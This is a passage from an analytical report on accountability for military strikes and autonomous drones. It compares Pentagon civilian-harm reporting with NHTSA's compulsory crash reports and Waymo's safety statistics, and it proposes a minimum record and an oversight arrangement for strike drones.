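The American government sometimes reopens old cases of civilian deaths, which suggests it is not simply indifferent to them. In 2025 its Africa Command reviewed an April 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, after civil society groups sent new information. Investigators re-examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and acknowledged the death of a teenage boy, in addition to the woman and child they had already recorded. The Pentagon also added eight deaths from a 2018 operation in Iraq, after site visits and interviews with witnesses.

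The commanders' resistance is stronger evidence against the charge, because they were contradicting a new superior. They argued from military interest as well as compassion. Officers told the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and damages alliances, and Central Command wrote that the programme had made it "more lethal". These reasons make their concern more credible, because they would matter even to an officer who cared little about foreign civilians.

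There is also good evidence for the charge, most of it about the political leadership. Hegseth overruled the commanders to cut a programme that cost about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget. The Pentagon decided not to make condolence payments for any of the three Yemen strikes and gave no reason in its report. It also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Pentagon's remark about its mandate to "embrace risk" is weak evidence, because the spokesperson was talking about crashes of prototype drones.

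The official toll rose from two in 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026) to 153 in 2025, but the totals are hard to compare because American forces also bombed Yemen much more heavily in 2025. Deaths per strike would be a fairer measure, but the annual report doesn't give the number of strikes. The 2024 figure was probably also too low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Pentagon has not acknowledged any civilian deaths from its 2024 strikes in Yemen, while Mwatana attributes five to the operation under President Biden that ran from December 2023 to January 2025.

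It is also unclear whether the cuts led to deaths. The Yemen strikes were in April 2025, about two months after officials proposed the changes. An official at one command, which the inspector general did not name, said the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March. The cuts more plausibly contributed to the deaths at Minab, because a red team's job is to look for outdated intelligence, and Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left when the war began. But a full staff might also have failed to notice the school, and only the unpublished inquiry could show at which step someone should have noticed it.

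The Pentagon's instruction already requires investigators to identify and document the causes of civilian harm. An enemy would learn very little if the annual table had a column giving the cause by category, such as "misidentified target", "missed target" or "civilians not detected". The column would have had three entries for Yemen in 2025.

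## Self-driving cars: what compulsory crash reports make possible, and the records drones would need

Companies that run automated cars on American roads must report their crashes to the government, which publishes most of each report. One company, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, so anyone can calculate how often they crash and debate the result. Outsiders have no similar data for any of the strike drones described so far.

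### Five days to report a serious crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, first ordered companies to report these crashes in June 2021. Its current rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply to a list of companies ranging from large carmakers to start-ups with prototypes. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some circumstances, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible.

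| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report for this alone | 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

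A crash counts if the software was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company must report a crash even if the software handed over control two seconds before the impact. Companies must also report crashes they know about only from a lawsuit, a customer or a news story, even if they haven't verified them. Late, incomplete or false reporting can cost a company $27,874 a day per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

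Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In its order, NHTSA warns them that it intends to publish the rest, and cites the Supreme Court's ruling in the grocery case. The Pentagon could put a similar warning in the rules of its drone contests.

The early versions of the order required reports of almost any contact, often from several companies about the same crash. In 2025 NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold, dropped most duplicate reports and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version left out some crashes and did little about companies that underreport. NHTSA also removed the postcode from the form in June 2025,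 which made it harder to compare a crash with local driving. It restored the postcode in September.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged after receiving fourteen public comments and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. Otherwise, the order lapses in April 2028. NHTSA estimates that reporting takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. It refused to add near misses because of the extra burden. Under the same rule for drones, a V-BAT that failed to notice a Cessna but did not hit it would not appear in the record.

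### 182 crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

0.67 × 271.3 = 182 crashes

3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 crashes

1 − 182 ÷ 1,023 = 82% fewer

Luck has little effect on a count this large. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.58 to 0.78. Waymo includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and it lists the federal report number of every crash it counted. Anyone who suspects that Waymo left out a crash can look for it in the government's files.

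The human rate is easier to dispute. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this correction the rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile.

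The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or involved no real crash, and two more whose written accounts were too incomplete to judge. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

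| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Waymo's advantage | 82% | 68% |
| Area for the human rate | Weighted towards districts where Waymo drives | Whole urban area |
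| Correction for unreported human crashes | Yes | No |

The two analyses agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes, which Teoh and colleagues put at 81%, but they use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues' rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo didn't drive.

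A harsh test is to compare Waymo's own figure of 0.67 with the institute's human rate of 1.49 for all the cities, without any correction. Waymo's figure is still 55% lower. The comparison is rough because the years and cities don't match exactly, but only a large error would erase the advantage.

Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage from Waymo, so they could check the company's method but not its mileage figures. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That can't fully explain the lower injury rate, because airbag deployments also fell by 82% in Waymo's analysis and don't depend on whether anyone is in the car. Both analyses leave out motorways, and analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports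 that an insurers' association also wants data on causes and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have expected only 1.1. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths.

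A crash rate also leaves out failures that don't involve a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

### Crash counts without a denominator

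NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers it, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report. They couldn't calculate a comparable rate for Cruise, so its 41 crashes are about as hard to interpret as the V-BAT's fifty.

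Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee honest or complete reports. Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and later accepted a consent order from NHTSA. Nearly all the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with Tesla's records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. NHTSA is planning a rule that would identify measures for tracking the safety of automated cars, according to an entry published by the Office of Management and Budget. Compulsory reporting of mileage would be an obvious measure to include.

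Databases built from press reports have a bigger problem, because they don't record the miles or flights that went well and their counts depend on what journalists notice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that finds AI incidents in news articles, and the AI Incident Database also relies heavily on the press. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur.

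Suppose drones have 1,000 harmless failures and ten that kill someone, and newspapers report 2% of the harmless ones and 80% of the deadly ones. A database built from those reports would hold 20 harmless failures and eight deadly ones. It would suggest that 29% of failures are deadly, when the real share is 1%. If editors lost interest in drones the following year, the count would fall even if the drones hadn't improved.

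### The minimum record for a drone

A drone record needs an entry for every attempted launch, because the successes are part of the denominator. Eight kinds of information would be enough to answer most of the questions that buyers and critics ask:

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Software version, with the hardware and settings | Do these results apply to the drone in service now? |
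| Light, weather, terrain, jamming, and the targets and bystanders in view | Where does the drone work, and where does it fail? |
| Every attempted launch, including failed ones | Out of how many attempts? |
| Outcome of each stage: launch, flight, navigation, recognition, hit, explosion | Which part failed? |
| Every time a pilot took over, corrected the software or called off an attack | How much of the result came from the software? |
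| Raw logs and video | Is the summary accurate? |
| Who judged success, and by what rule | Would someone else count it the same way? |
| Later findings on who was harmed | Did the drone hit what its operators intended, and whom did it hurt? |

The crew should open the entry before launch, with the drone's serial number, software version and intended target. If the drone then disappears, the entry stays open and someone has to account for it. Auditors can compare the entries with the brigade's remaining stock. If a brigade received 500 strike drones, has 120 left and recorded the loss of 340, 40 are unaccounted for. If a drone fails to start twice and then flies, that should count as three attempts with one drone.

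The software version matters even for cars. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Better software might explain the fall, but if the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 11% of the time. Waymo combines results from all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each version. A force with thousands of drone launches a month could more easily separate its results by version.

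Someone has to measure the jamming independently of what happened to the drone. Otherwise a crew that loses a drone to a faulty radio may record the cause as enemy jamming because it can't think of another.

Pilot interventions can change the result just as much. Suppose software starts 100 attacks. Pilots take over 20 that are going wrong and hit the target in 15 of them, while the software hits the target in 72 of the other 80. Together, they hit 87% of the time. If all 20 attacks would have missed without help, the software alone would have hit 72% of the time. A maker that leaves out the takeovers can advertise 90%. NHTSA's 30-second rule prevents this omission for cars. A drone version would count every attack in which the software had control at any point in the final approach.

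The record should also include attacks that a pilot called off, because engineers need to know about them before letting the drone attack without a pilot.

The military can keep the raw logs secret and still protect the record against tampering. When a flight ends, the unit can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the log and send only that to the record's keeper. If anyone later changes the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the one the keeper holds. Someone could still falsify data before the first fingerprint is made, but it would be much harder to rewrite a crash report months later, as the V-BAT whistleblower alleges Shield AI did.

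A drone's maker, or a unit that earns points for hits, shouldn't be the only judge of whether a strike succeeded. Teoh and colleagues required two of the three authors to agree on how to classify each crash, and discussed those on which they didn't. They compared their judgements with signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they didn't. Reviewers of drone strikes could similarly have two people grade the same video separately and publish how often they disagree.

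Findings about harm often arrive late, so the part of the entry that covers harm should stay open for years. As with cars, an allegation should be enough to add a note, clearly labeled as an allegation until investigators confirm or reject it. If nobody has investigated a strike, the entry should read "unknown" rather than "no civilians harmed".

### Why a battlefield is harder than a street

Enemies study drones to defeat them, so a hit rate from spring may be useless by autumn. Waymo can combine years of driving into one figure because other drivers don't study its software to make it crash. Drones may need a new figure every few weeks, each based on fewer flights and so with a wider confidence interval. The fairest benchmark would be piloted drones that attacked similar targets on the same part of the front in the same weeks, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same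 districts.

A car's records usually survive a crash, but a strike drone destroys its own when it succeeds. The onboard logs that survive come mostly from duds and crashes, so a sample of recovered drones would make the fleet look less reliable than it is. If a drone picks its target after losing its link to the ground station, the station has no record of that decision either, and it is the one investigators most need to see.

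Car crashes also leave records that the company doesn't control, such as police reports, hospital records and insurance claims. Waymo requests police reports to establish whether injuries were serious. After a drone strike behind enemy lines, the victims usually can't sue the maker, and investigators may have only a satellite image until the front moves, so some strike records will never be complete.

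It is also less clear what counts as success for a drone. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies wouldn't have to make many judgement calls. Reporting whether an airbag opened, for example, takes no judgement. Drone crews can report launches and lost links just as objectively, but a drone is supposed to cause damage, so someone has to decide whether it damaged the right thing.

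The record would still be practical. Crews under fire won't fill in a long form, but Ukrainian crews already report their missions through Mission Control, and software could add the time, version and serial number automatically.

### Who should keep the records

NHTSA can demand reports from companies, investigate defects and seek fines. An inspectorate for drones would need similar powers over manufacturers, as well as security clearances and the authority to ground drones running a faulty software version. It could receive records every day and visit units while witnesses still remember what happened. But it would normally be part of the defence ministry, which could weaken it. Hegseth cut three-quarters of the civilian posts in the Pentagon's testing office with one order, so parliament would have to protect the inspectorate's staff and budget in law and make sure the ministry complied.

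A parliament's auditor is harder for a defence minister to weaken. GAO answers to Congress, and its work on Patriot shows that auditors can assess a weapon without having built it. But auditors usually start work after the event. In the Patriot case, they could show that evidence was lacking but couldn't replace data that crews had never recorded. An auditor's office also isn't set up to process records of thousands of drone launches a day.

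Buying states that shared their records would have more flights to learn from. If five armies flew the same version in similar conditions and each recorded 18 hits in 20 attempts, their combined 90 hits in 100 would narrow the confidence interval by more than half. A maker would also find it harder to show each customer only its best trial. But states may not want allies to know about their failures, and a leak from one member would expose every member's records. Buyers also have little reason to investigate harm to foreign civilians.

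The most workable arrangement is probably to let an inspectorate keep the full records and give the auditor the right to check them. States that buy the drones could exchange totals for each software version, which would help small countries that can't afford many test flights. The inspectorate could publish yearly totals where secrecy allows.

The auditor wouldn't need to examine every launch. It could pick 59 serial numbers at random from the factory's delivery list and ask what happened to each drone. If 5% of the drones were missing from the records, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

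1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95

or 95%.
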